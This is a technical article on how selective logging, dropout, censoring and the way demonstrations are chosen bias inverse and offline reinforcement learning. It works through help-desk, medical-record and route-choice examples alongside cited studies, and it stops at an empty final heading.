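The size of the error depends on how precisely people choose. Some versions of the model use e^(β*R*) instead of e^*R*, where a high β describes someone who almost always takes the best option and a β of zero someone who chooses at random. The apparent difference between the routes is then ln 9 divided by β. With a β of 10 it is 0.22, because a precise driver would need only a slight preference to choose one route nine times out of ten.

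Most methods score a route by a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, rather than scoring each route separately. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual fitting procedure, which adjusts the weights until the model's average features match those of the demonstrations. If the log over-represents motorway trips, the weight on motorways goes up. If trips are lost for reasons unrelated to any of the features, such as a recorder that fails at random, the averages and the weights stay the same.

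Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They split twelve weeks of location data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% because the trips were too short, went in circles or had noisy signals. Each of these sensible reasons is also a selection rule. If signals were noisier among tall buildings, for instance, the model would underestimate how attractive drivers found city-centre streets. Discarding circular trips would also make the model undervalue loops if it still counted them among the possible routes. The researchers compared each trip only with other reasonably good routes, which reduces this bias by limiting loops among the alternatives as well as in the data.

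The result is exact only when actions have predictable outcomes. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. If a log mostly keeps lucky episodes, that assumption is poor, and the inferred reward may be high for outcomes that people reached by chance rather than sought.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that fine-tuning a language model on example answers is equivalent to a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method called IQ-Learn. The model's scores for possible next words can therefore be read as estimates of value. Taking logarithms of the formula for imitating kept episodes shows that selection changes the log-probability of each action by ln *K(s, a)* − ln *K(s)*. So if a developer extracts values from a model trained on selected answers, those values will also reflect the selection rule.

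### Why kept data cannot separate preference from selection

At least three explanations fit a log with nine times as many trips on the first route as on the second:

| What is going on | First route's true advantage | First route's trips kept | Second route's trips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver has no preference | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| The log is fair | 2.2 | 50% | 50% |
| The log favours the second route | 4.4 | 10% | 90% |

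In the last case, the driver takes the first route 81 times as often as the second, and selection reduces this ratio to nine. A longer log would estimate the ratio of nine more precisely, but it would contain no other information. In general, we can add any amount to an episode's reward and subtract the same amount from the logarithm of its selection probability, and the kept data will look the same. The only constraint is that no selection probability can exceed 1, which we can meet by scaling all of them down by the same factor.

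Transport economists have known a version of this problem since the 1970s. Their standard *logit* model has the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy model, applied to a single choice, and gives each means of transport a constant for its general appeal. To get enough train passengers in a study, researchers often recruit at stations, which selects people by the choice they made. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, recall the well-known result that this shifts each constant by the logarithm of the sampling probability and leaves the other estimates unbiased. The constant and the sampling term cannot be estimated separately because "only the sum is identified".

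The shift can be very large. Krueger, Bierlaire and Bansal (2022), in *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation*, studied travel in Chicago. A household survey gave them 12,593 usable trips, but only 45 were by taxi, so they added 20,000 taxi trips from city records and 40,000 trips with services like Uber. Taxis account for 0.4% of trips in the city but 27.6% of the combined sample, while cars account for 52.1% of trips but only 6.6% of the sample. By my calculation, a plain logit model that ignored this would overstate the odds of choosing a taxi over a car by a factor of more than 500, or about 6.3 in log-odds. Krueger and colleagues could correct for the sampling because the survey provided each option's true share, which the trip records alone could not.

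A richer model can sometimes separate the two terms. In a nested logit model, some options are closer substitutes than others, which restricts the patterns that preferences can produce. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 507,600 travellers choosing between a train, a car and a planned high-speed line called Swissmetro, then drew samples that heavily over-represented train passengers. Their method correctly estimated how much the sampling had shifted the car's constant, without using the sampling rates. For Swissmetro, which had no close substitute in the model, it could recover only the sum of the two terms. The method works because the analyst assumed the right pattern of substitution. With a wrong one, an analyst could mistake a preference for a sampling effect.

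Qiu and colleagues prove a general result about the average effect of a treatment. The selected data determine this effect only if the analyst's assumptions rule out every case in which two populations with different average effects produce the same selected data. The assumptions can be about the population, the selection rule or both, but the analyst has to supply them.

### Episodes that are never kept look forbidden

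The logarithm of an episode's selection probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. An episode that is never recorded therefore looks infinitely bad, which naturally suggests that something prevents it.

Some methods deliberately treat missing behaviour as evidence of a constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and use the maximum-entropy model to predict which routes people would take. If a route predicted to be common is missing from the demonstrations, they infer that a constraint rules it out. Their algorithm looks for the constraint that rules out as much of the predicted behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstrated behaviour. It adds constraints one at a time until they stop improving the fit by much.

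In one experiment, 16 volunteers were recorded walking around an obstacle on the floor. An algorithm given the recordings but no information about the obstacle found that people were avoiding the middle of the room. It also marked as forbidden three spots that had no obstacle.

The method must be given the reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. It also needs a limit on which constraints it considers. Scobee and Sastry note that, without such a limit, the best fit is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

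In their simulations, false constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. This is expected when routes are missing by chance, because a longer log will eventually include them. But if the selection rule excludes a route, more data makes the error worse. Suppose the model gives a certain route a 10% probability. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, a ban on that route makes each demonstration of another route 1/0.9 times as likely. After 50 demonstrations, the ban fits the data about 190 times as well as no ban, and after 100, more than 37,000 times as well. The result is the same whether the route is closed or the camera doesn't cover it.

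Scobee and Sastry's appendix contains a close precedent for the formula for imitating kept episodes. In a random environment, an allowed action may lead to a forbidden situation, and they assume nobody would submit such an episode as a demonstration. They therefore multiply each action's probability by its chance of avoiding forbidden situations at the next step, and rescale. If people choose two actions equally often, and one goes wrong 40% of the time while the other never does, the first will make up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the demonstrated choices. They warn that the adjusted probabilities describe apparent behaviour in the selected episodes, and that the environment itself hasn't changed.

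### Which losses harm which learners

The same gap in a log can badly distort what one method learns without affecting another. The table applies five selection rules to the help desk's 1,000 calls and compares three ways to learn from the calls that remain. Averaging calculates a success rate for each fix, and plain imitation copies every logged call, successful or not. All the figures follow from the call counts given earlier.

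| What the log keeps | Averaging: success rates of A and B | Plain imitation: use of A | Success conditioning: use of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60% and 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 20% of A's calls, 90% of B's | 60% and 40% | 18% | 25% |
| All successes, half of the failures | 75% and 57% | 53% | 60% |
| All successes, 90% of A's failures, 20% of B's | 62.5% and 76.9% | 65% | 60% |
| 20% of A's successes, 90% of B's, no failures | 100% and 100% | 25% | 25% |

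As in the first help-desk examples, averaging is safe when loss depends only on the action, but not when it depends on the outcome.

Plain imitation, by contrast, ignores outcomes, so it is misled when the log loses more of one action's calls than another's. Losing failures can even help it, because a larger share of the remaining calls went well. In the fourth row, averaging outcomes makes B look far better, but an imitator trained on the same log learns to use A more often. The same losses affect inverse reinforcement learning, which also depends on how often people chose each action.

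Success conditioning doesn't use failures, so it doesn't matter how many are missing or why. But the log must keep the same share of each action's successes. Losing 80% of all successes at random would leave fewer examples in the same proportions, while losing 80% of A's successes and 10% of B's produces the trainees who use B in three calls out of four. Nobody can tell from the remaining successes alone which has happened. Propensity weighting can restore the proportions if somebody knows the submission rates.

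## What does offline reinforcement learning infer when episodes break off or rewards are missing?

In the examples so far, a help-desk call was usually one choice followed by one result. Most offline reinforcement learning methods divide an episode into *transitions*, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. They then estimate an action's value as the average, over its logged transitions, of the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. This relation, the *Bellman equation*, lets dynamic programming combine parts of different episodes, but it also carries any error in a late step back to the decisions before it.

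Suppose staff restart a router remotely on each of 1,000 calls. The light turns green on 500 calls and stays red on the other 500. As in the earlier example, 90% of green-light calls end well, but only 10% of red-light calls do. If a call that ends well earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns a reward, a green light is worth 0.9 and a red light 0.1. Restarting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

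### Deleted episodes distort the dynamics

Now suppose the desk saves space by deleting four-fifths of its failed calls, from the first step to the last.

| Light after the restart | Calls made | Successes kept | Failures kept | Calls in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 500 | 450 | 10 | 460 |
| Red | 500 | 50 | 90 | 140 |

In the log, a restart turns the light green in 460 of 600 calls, or 77%, but the routers work no better than before. Red-light calls fail more often, so deleting failed calls removed a larger share of them.

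Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let *K(s, a, s′)* be the chance that the log keeps an episode in which action *a* in situation *s* led to situation *s′*, and *K(s, a)* the average of this chance over all next situations. Then

P_kept(*s′*|*s, a*) = P(*s′*|*s, a*) × *K(s, a, s′)* / *K(s, a)*

The true chance of a green light is 0.5, but the log keeps 92% of green-light calls and only 60% of all calls, so the apparent chance is 0.5 × 0.92/0.6 = 0.77. The log overrepresents transitions into situations from which episodes tend to be kept, so the learned values include good luck as if it were an effect of the action. The estimated transition probabilities are correct only if the chance that a transition is kept doesn't depend on the next situation.

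Correcting only the outcomes can turn a correct ranking of actions into a wrong one. Suppose staff can also send an engineer immediately, which succeeds 60% of the time. In the log, after the same deletions, the engineer succeeds in 88% of calls and the restart in 83%. Both figures are too high, but their order is right. An analyst then learns the true success rates from customer surveys: 90% after a green light, 10% after a red one and 60% with an engineer. If the analyst combines these with the logged transitions, restarting is worth 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.71 and wrongly looks better than sending the engineer.

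### When an episode breaks off

Unlike a deleted call, one that breaks off leaves a record of everything up to the break. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, studied this kind of loss in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses a log of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another policy would do. They assume that an episode doesn't resume once its record has stopped.

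Whether the break does any harm depends on its cause. Some callers hang up because they have been on hold for a long time. The telephone exchange records hold times, so the data lost this way are missing at random. The data are not missing at random when callers hang up because their connection has just come back, since the desk has no record of that.

Wang and colleagues prove that, when the data lost to dropout are missing at random, an evaluation that uses only the complete transitions is *consistent*, meaning it approaches the true value as the data grow. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, under which the correct values make the average error zero for every situation and action. The error is the reward plus the next situation's value, minus the action's estimated value. Dropout multiplies each error by 1 if the transition is in the log and by 0 if it isn't. If dropout depends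 only on the situation and action, the average of this product is the recording rate times the average error, which is still zero, so the correct values still solve the equation. If dropout depends on the reward or the next situation, the average no longer factors this way, and the estimate can be biased.

People sometimes treat an episode breaking off as a bad event and assign it a penalty of, say, −10 or −100. Wang and colleagues object that the size of the penalty can strongly affect the result. Using a penalty also changes the question, which was how well the policy would do if nothing were missing.

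One approach is propensity weighting, which relies on an estimate of each transition's chance of being recorded. That chance depends on rewards and situations that the log lacks, so estimating it requires a *shadow variable*. This variable is recorded for everyone and is related to the missing outcome, but it is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing once the outcome and the other recorded facts are known.

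One of their examples is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, in which some teachers' assessments were missing. A teacher's decision to respond may depend on what the teacher thinks of the pupil, but probably not on a separate report by the parents. The parents' report can therefore serve as a shadow variable. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Parents' report | Pupils | Teacher reports a problem | Teacher reports no problem | No assessment |
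|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 100 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| Not worried | 100 | 10 | 64 | 26 |

Teachers reported a problem in 40 of the 136 assessments (29%). Let each of those 40 stand for *u* pupils and each of the others for *v* pupils. The weighted assessments must add up to 100 pupils in each row, so 30*u* + 32*v* = 100 and 10*u* + 64*v* = 100, which gives *u* = 2 and *v* = 1.25. Teachers therefore responded for half of the pupils with problems and 80% of the others, and the true share with problems is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

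The two equations have a single solution only if both requirements hold. If the parents' reports were unrelated to the teachers' assessments, the equations would contain the same information. If the parents' reports directly affected the teachers' response rates, each row would need its own *u* and *v*, leaving two equations with four unknowns.

Wang and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where episodes with higher rewards were more likely to break off. With 1,000 episodes of up to ten steps, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61 on average, while the two versions of the corrected estimate were off by 0.02 or less. When data were missing at random, the uncorrected error was only 0.03. The uncorrected method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 90% of runs with 500 episodes but only 82% with 1,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong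 value.

The researchers also used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to evaluate treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 72% of patients had incomplete records for the 48-hour study period, mostly because they left intensive care early. Patients who leave early tend to be healthier, so ignoring them should make treatment look worse. The correction raised the estimates for all four policies, whose true values are unknown, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, with standard errors of 0.33 to 0.61.

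The researchers therefore simulated dropout in 4,490 complete records by removing later steps, more often when patients were doing well. The estimate for the doctors' own policy fell from 1.08 to 0.50, and the correction raised it to 0.99. For three learned policies, dropout lowered the estimates by about 0.7, and the corrected estimates were within 0.1 of the originals. These results are encouraging, but the standard errors after dropout were about 0.5 to 0.8. The test also favoured the method, because the dropout model used the same variables that the researchers had used to remove the data.

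The method's main assumption is harder to defend on real records. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness, and the method assumes that this score has no further bearing on discharge once the current one is known. That assumption fails if doctors discharge patients partly because their scores are improving.

### When only the rewards are missing

A reward can be missing even though the episode continues, as when a patient skips a quality-of-life questionnaire but has blood tests the next week. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use the next situation as the shadow variable, so they don't need to find an extra one. They assume that, given the current situation, action and reward, the next situation is independent of whether the reward was recorded.

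Their method doesn't estimate anyone's chance of responding. It looks for a *bridge function*, which assigns a number to each combination of situation, action and next situation. For any given reward, these numbers must average out to that reward:

E[*b(s, a, s′)* | *r, s, a*] = *r*

Suppose 100 patients feel well, which counts as a reward of 1, and 100 feel unwell, which counts as 0. If 90 of the well patients and 30 of the unwell ones answer the questionnaire, the average recorded reward is 90/120 = 0.75, while the true average is 0.5. Replacing each missing reward with the recorded average would still give 0.75.

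Suppose also that the next blood test is good for 80% of well patients and 30% of unwell ones. We can estimate these percentages from the patients who answered, because by assumption the test result has no separate connection with answering. The bridge function's values for a good and a bad test must then satisfy

0.8 × good + 0.2 × bad = 1
0.3 × good + 0.7 × bad = 0

The solution is 1.4 for a good test and −0.6 for a bad one. Neither is a possible reward, but they give the right total. Of the 80 patients who didn't answer, 29 have good tests and 51 have bad ones. Their values add up to 29 × 1.4 − 51 × 0.6 = 10, which is the number of well patients among them. Adding the 90 who said they were well gives 100 out of 200, or 50%.

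The next situation must contain enough information about the reward. If good tests occurred in 51% of well patients and 49% of unwell ones, for example, the values would be 25.5 and −24.5, and a few unusual patients could change the result completely. Wei and colleagues also require every kind of reward to have some chance of being recorded.

The researchers tested the method on 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using ten four-hour steps per patient. The reward was the fall in SOFA, a score for organ failure. All the rewards were known, so they hid some, mostly low ones, and compared each method's estimate with the estimate from the complete data.

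| Rewards hidden | Complete data | Bridge function | Propensity weighting | Gaps ignored | Gaps filled by regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

(The figures for complete data fall because the policy under evaluation gives lower doses after a missing reward.)

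The bridge function did best at every level, but with 80% of rewards hidden its estimate was still more than twice the reference value. The comparison with propensity weighting is also somewhat unfair because the researchers adapted that method from Wang and colleagues' work on dropout.

A larger problem is that the recorded situation includes the SOFA score, so anyone could have recovered a hidden reward by subtracting one score from the next. The method will probably do worse on something like a skipped questionnaire, because few missing rewards in practice can be recovered this easily. In the researchers' simulations, its advantage also narrowed when the reward was a simple linear function of the situation.

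### When the outcome is a length of time

Some outcomes are durations, such as how long a patient survives or how long a customer stays. If observation ends before the patient dies or the customer leaves, the duration is *censored*, and the log contains only a minimum, such as eight months for a customer who joined eight months ago and is still there.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) shows that standard evaluation methods can underestimate durations when they treat the end of observation as the end of the duration. Let *S* be the true probability that the duration exceeds time *t*, and *G* the probability that observation lasts beyond *t*. If the duration and the length of observation are independent for a given kind of person and action, the methods estimate *S* × *G* instead of *S*. The bias is *S*(*G* − 1),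 which is never positive.

For example, if 60% of customers stay for more than a year and the company observes 70% of them for that long, the estimate will be 42%. This bias remains even if observation ends completely at random. It doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, because their method leaves out incomplete transitions, whereas here an incomplete record counts as a complete one with a shorter duration. Leaving out the censored customers wouldn't help, because those who stay longest are the most likely to be censored.

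Censoring can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of customers who receive offer A stay for a year, compared with 50% for offer B, but the company observes only 70% of the A group and 90% of the B group for the full year. If it counts the rest as having left, it will estimate retention at 42% for A and 45% for B.

Dividing by *G* restores the figures of 60% and 50%. Kubota and colleagues combine this division with the usual weighting for differences between the logging policy and the new one. A second version adds a model that predicts durations. Its estimate is unbiased if *G* is correct and at least one of the duration model and the logging policy's probabilities is correct.

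Their most realistic test used data from a Starbucks customer app to simulate how long people take to make a purchase after receiving an offer, up to a limit of 120 hours. The researchers added censoring that depended on age and income. The standard weighting method had a squared bias of 213.7, or a bias of about 15 hours. Correcting for censoring reduced the squared bias to 1.4, or a bias of about one hour. The version with the added model had slightly more bias but the lowest total error.

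At least as the appendix describes it, the test mislabels some offers that expire without a purchase. These are censored cases, but after the researchers add artificial censoring, their formula labels them as purchases unless the artificial censoring came first. This is the same kind of mistake that their method is meant to correct, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

Better estimates led to only slightly better decisions. In a related test with a limited budget, policies learned with the corrected model-based method led to a purchase after 38.2 hours on average, compared with 39.1 hours without the correction. One likely reason is that the artificial censoring depended on the customer and not on the offer. For a given customer, it shortened the apparent times for all offers in much the same way, so the ranking of the offers changed little.

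### When selection helps

Selection can also provide useful information that the rewards lack. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline methods on data with deliberately wrong rewards, which they made by setting every reward to zero, substituting random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversing the signs so that good behaviour received less reward than bad. One task was *hopper*, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. On several hopper datasets, the policies that an algorithm called ATAC learned from the wrong rewards moved better than the policy that had produced the data, and in some cases better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

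Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of two causes, the first of which is *pessimism*. Offline methods can't try an unfamiliar action, so many assume it will turn out badly. Some subtract a penalty that is larger when there are fewer relevant records, and others search for a policy that does well even under the worst values consistent with the data. A sufficiently pessimistic method therefore learns to stay in situations the data cover and to avoid actions that will lead out of them later. The researchers call this a "survival instinct".

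The second cause is how the data was collected. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes are the ones in which it stayed upright. In one dataset, an episode's score was almost proportional to its length. When training on wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the transitions that ended these episodes, so the data didn't show what came after a fall. A pessimistic method assumes the worst about anything the data doesn't show, and the robot can avoid that only by continuing to hop. Ending episodes at a fall therefore encourages the robot to stay upright, as a reward for doing so would.

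Li and colleagues call data with this property *positively biased*. Roughly, any policy that stays within the data and does well by a wrong reward must also do well by the true one. The formal definition covers, for each reward in a chosen set of possibly wrong ones, every policy that meets two conditions. The policy's expected amount of leaving the data is at most δ, and its return by that reward is within δ of the highest return among policies that never leave the data. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if the *true* return of every such policy is within ε, plus a term of order δ, of the best possible. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite if ε is zero.

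A sufficiently pessimistic method will then provably learn a nearly optimal policy from any reward in the set, as long as the data cover what the best policy would do. Data from an optimal policy satisfy the definition for every possible reward, because staying within them requires acting optimally. Data from non-experts can be just as useful if the poor episodes are cut short.

The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, using five methods and dozens of datasets, and the failures fit their explanation fairly well:

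- In *halfcheetah*, another simulated running task, every episode has the same length, so length contains no information about quality. Except on expert data, the wrong rewards mostly led to policies no better than the logging policy or a plain imitation of it.
- Some hopper and walking datasets mix the behaviour of many different policies. There are then several ways to stay within the data, some of them bad, and the methods generally needed the true reward to tell them apart.
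- Less pessimistic methods were less reliable. CQL, the method that did better than the Decision Transformer at 2048, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking task.

More varied data can therefore do harm when the reward is poor, although researchers usually want as much variety as possible. The results also cast doubt on some benchmark scores, since a method may score well without learning much from the reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training each method on wrong rewards to see how much its score depends on the right ones.

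They warn that the bias can also be negative, in which case even the right reward may not lead to good behaviour. This could happen with the sepsis records. A hopper episode breaks off when things go badly, but many sepsis records break off because the patient has recovered enough to leave. If a pessimistic method treated everything after that point as unknown and therefore bad, it would learn to avoid the treatments that get patients out of intensive care.

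### What pessimism cannot correct

Pessimism protects well against having too few records. Suppose staff have tried a third fix, C, only twice, and it worked both times. Its success rate in the log is 100%, but two records are too few to rely on. A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from this rate, commonly a constant divided by the square root of the number of records. With a constant of 1, C's score is 1 − 1/√2 = 0.29, so the method will prefer a fix with a longer record.

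The same penalty does little to correct for outcomes that the desk recorded selectively. In the first help-desk example, the log held 480 calls with fix A and 260 with fix B, but most of B's failures were missing.

| | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate in the log | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| After the penalty | 57.9% | 70.7% |
| After the penalty, with 100 times as many calls | 62.0% | 76.3% |

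B still looks better, and a larger log shrinks the penalty without reducing the bias. A constant of about 9 would put A ahead in the original log, but only because B happens to have fewer records. If the desk had made three times as many B calls, with the same recording rates, B would rank ahead even with that constant. The number of records indicates how precise an average is, but not which outcomes are missing from it.

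Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover deleted episodes either. It allows for wrong rewards and narrow coverage, but it assumes that the logged transitions follow the true dynamics, and deleting failed calls breaks this assumption. In the restart example, the log still had 460 green lights and 140 red ones. With that much data on both outcomes, a pessimistic method would have done little to lower the estimate that a restart works 77% of the time.

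## What can be inferred from demonstrations that someone chose to show?

A trainer at the help desk records a router repair so that trainees can learn from it. The trainer chooses actions both to restore the connection and to teach, and may check a cable that is obviously fine to show trainees that it is there. The training department then chooses which recordings to keep and usually discards those of failed repairs.

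Inverse reinforcement learning normally models only the choice of actions, not the choice of which recordings to keep or show. If no recording contains a remote restart, the trainer may consider restarts a poor fix, may think trainees already know about them, or may have tried one in a failed repair whose recording the department discarded. Each explanation implies something different about the value of a restart.

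### Showing a task and doing it

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, so a *literal* person, who just wants to get somewhere, will take each route half the time. A *pedagogic* person, who wants the robot to learn that grass is allowed, will walk on the grass.

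Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this idea into a model. Their teacher imagines an observer who thinks people are simply doing the task, and who works out how probable each reward *R* is after watching an episode. The teacher then chooses what to show by this rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P_show(episode | *R*) ∝ P_observer(*R* | episode)^α

A teacher with a higher α picks the most informative episode more reliably. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether grass is allowed. The probability that it is allowed rises to 1 after a walk on the grass and falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a teacher with an α of 1 will choose the walk on the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75%, and one with an α of 2 will choose it 90% of the time.

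When α is 1 and every reward is equally likely at the start, showing is equivalent to doing the task normally and then keeping each episode with a probability inversely proportional to how common it is across all the possible rewards. Literal people take the pavement 75% of the time overall and the grass 25%, so a grass walk is three times as likely to be kept as a pavement walk. As with the calls that staff liked to submit, a learner that doesn't account for this selection infers a reward with an added term. Here the term favours the episodes that best distinguish one reward from another.

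Ho and colleagues tested the model on people they recruited online. In one experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show it to a partner and earned a bonus if the partner did well. For two of the goals, one way in signaled the goal more clearly than the other. People who had to show the goal used the clearer way in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

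The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took efficient routes. People demonstrating it wandered through several safe colours and revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. They won just as many points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

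A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing it. It probably helped that Ho and colleagues allowed only the goal tile to have a positive reward. Without that limit, the algorithm could have explained people's circling on the safe tiles by giving those tiles positive rewards too.

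### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

A learner can draw stronger conclusions when it knows it is being taught. If a person who is teaching always walks on the grass when it is allowed, a single walk on the pavement proves that the grass is forbidden. But a person who isn't teaching takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and a learner that assumes the walk was meant to teach will then be wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake is milder, because a learner that doesn't realize it is being taught will put the probability that the grass is forbidden at only 2/3, which is too cautious but in the right direction.

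Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. They treat the person and the learner as partners who share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the learner's conclusion, and rank the four combinations from best to worst:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic learner
2. pedagogic person, literal learner
3. literal person, literal learner
4. literal person, pedagogic learner

The proof ranks the four pairings of person and learner in three steps. A pedagogic learner is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. A pedagogic person has adapted to a literal learner, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal learner. A literal learner is the best partner for a literal person, so a literal person with a pedagogic learner ranks last. The proof allows ties and requires that the person's teaching helps a literal learner.

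Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As they expected, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model assumed, the pedagogic learner had done better.

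One reason is that people vary. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still ahead in this simulation, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

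A more accurate model of how people teach does not always help a learner infer rewards. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either did alone, but a learner that used the mixture was no better at inferring rewards. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, to which I have added a story. People leave a square by the north, middle or south street, on their way to a museum or a park. Of three museum-goers, two take the north street and one takes the middle street. Of six park-goers, two take the middle street and four take the south street.

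One model matches these proportions exactly. A second reverses them for park-goers, with two-thirds taking the middle street and one-third going south. The nine observed choices are four times as likely under the accurate model as under the inaccurate one. But going north or south reveals a person's destination under both models, so their inferences differ only for the three people on the middle street. The accurate model gives even odds for each of them, so the probability of inferring all three destinations correctly is 1/8, or 0.125. The inaccurate model gives two-to-one odds in favor of the park, which raises this probability to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148.

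The example depends on a second error. The learner assumes that both destinations are equally popular, but twice as many people were going to the park. The inaccurate model happens to offset this error. If the learner used the correct proportions, the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. But a learner seldom knows how common each reward is, so a model that predicts behaviour well can still be a poor guide to what people want.

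### Options that the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

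The options that a person chooses from are the *choice set*. In the maximum-entropy model, an option's probability depends on everything else in this set, so the learner has to know what is in it. Suppose the shopper's precision, β, is 1, and the robot considers it equally likely that the cheap bag is worth two points more to the shopper and that the flashy bag is. A shopper who saw both bags would have a 12% chance of buying the flashy one in the first case and an 88% chance in the second. If the robot believes that the shopper saw both, one purchase of the flashy bag makes it 88% confident that the shopper prefers that bag, and three make it 99.8% confident. If the robot knew that the shopper saw only the flashy bag, the robot would learn nothing from the purchases about which one the shopper prefers.

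Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one and by whether the best option was actually available to the person. They simulated 24 cases of each kind, in grids where a robot learned the penalties for crossing lava and for each extra step. The table shows how much return the robot lost, on average, compared with a robot given the real choice set.

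| The assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, and the worst case accounts for about half of it.

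The negative loss in the second row means that the error helped. If the person picked the best option of all, they would also have rejected the options wrongly assumed to be available, so the assumption still gives correct information about their preferences. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects of leaving options out and adding them cancel exactly when the person would choose the same thing from either set and mistaking one set for the other is as likely as the reverse. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced.

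The inference goes badly wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they had. In one case, the simulated person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the one with slightly less. The robot's assumed set contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route the person had turned down. The robot therefore inferred the opposite of the person's real preferences, concluding that they wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

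This reversal can't happen if the best option was open to the person, because they would have taken it. It also can't happen if the assumed set includes everything the person could do and they had at least two unequal options, because the set then contains something worse than their choice. The peanut shopper had only one option, so adding a single better one was enough to reverse the conclusion.

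Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the disasters less likely. But a larger set can also introduce errors, since adding options is what causes the mistake in the peanut example. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set included one more route, which avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. That addition led to a loss of 0.67.

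Another approach is to find out how people behave when their aims are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on behaviour alone can be very brittle when their model of the person is wrong. It proposes also collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, and learning from those examples how behaviour relates to reward. For instance, if shoppers asked to buy the cheapest peanuts came back with the flashy bag, a learner could discover that people overlook the cheaper one.

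### Unseen options and unrecorded episodes

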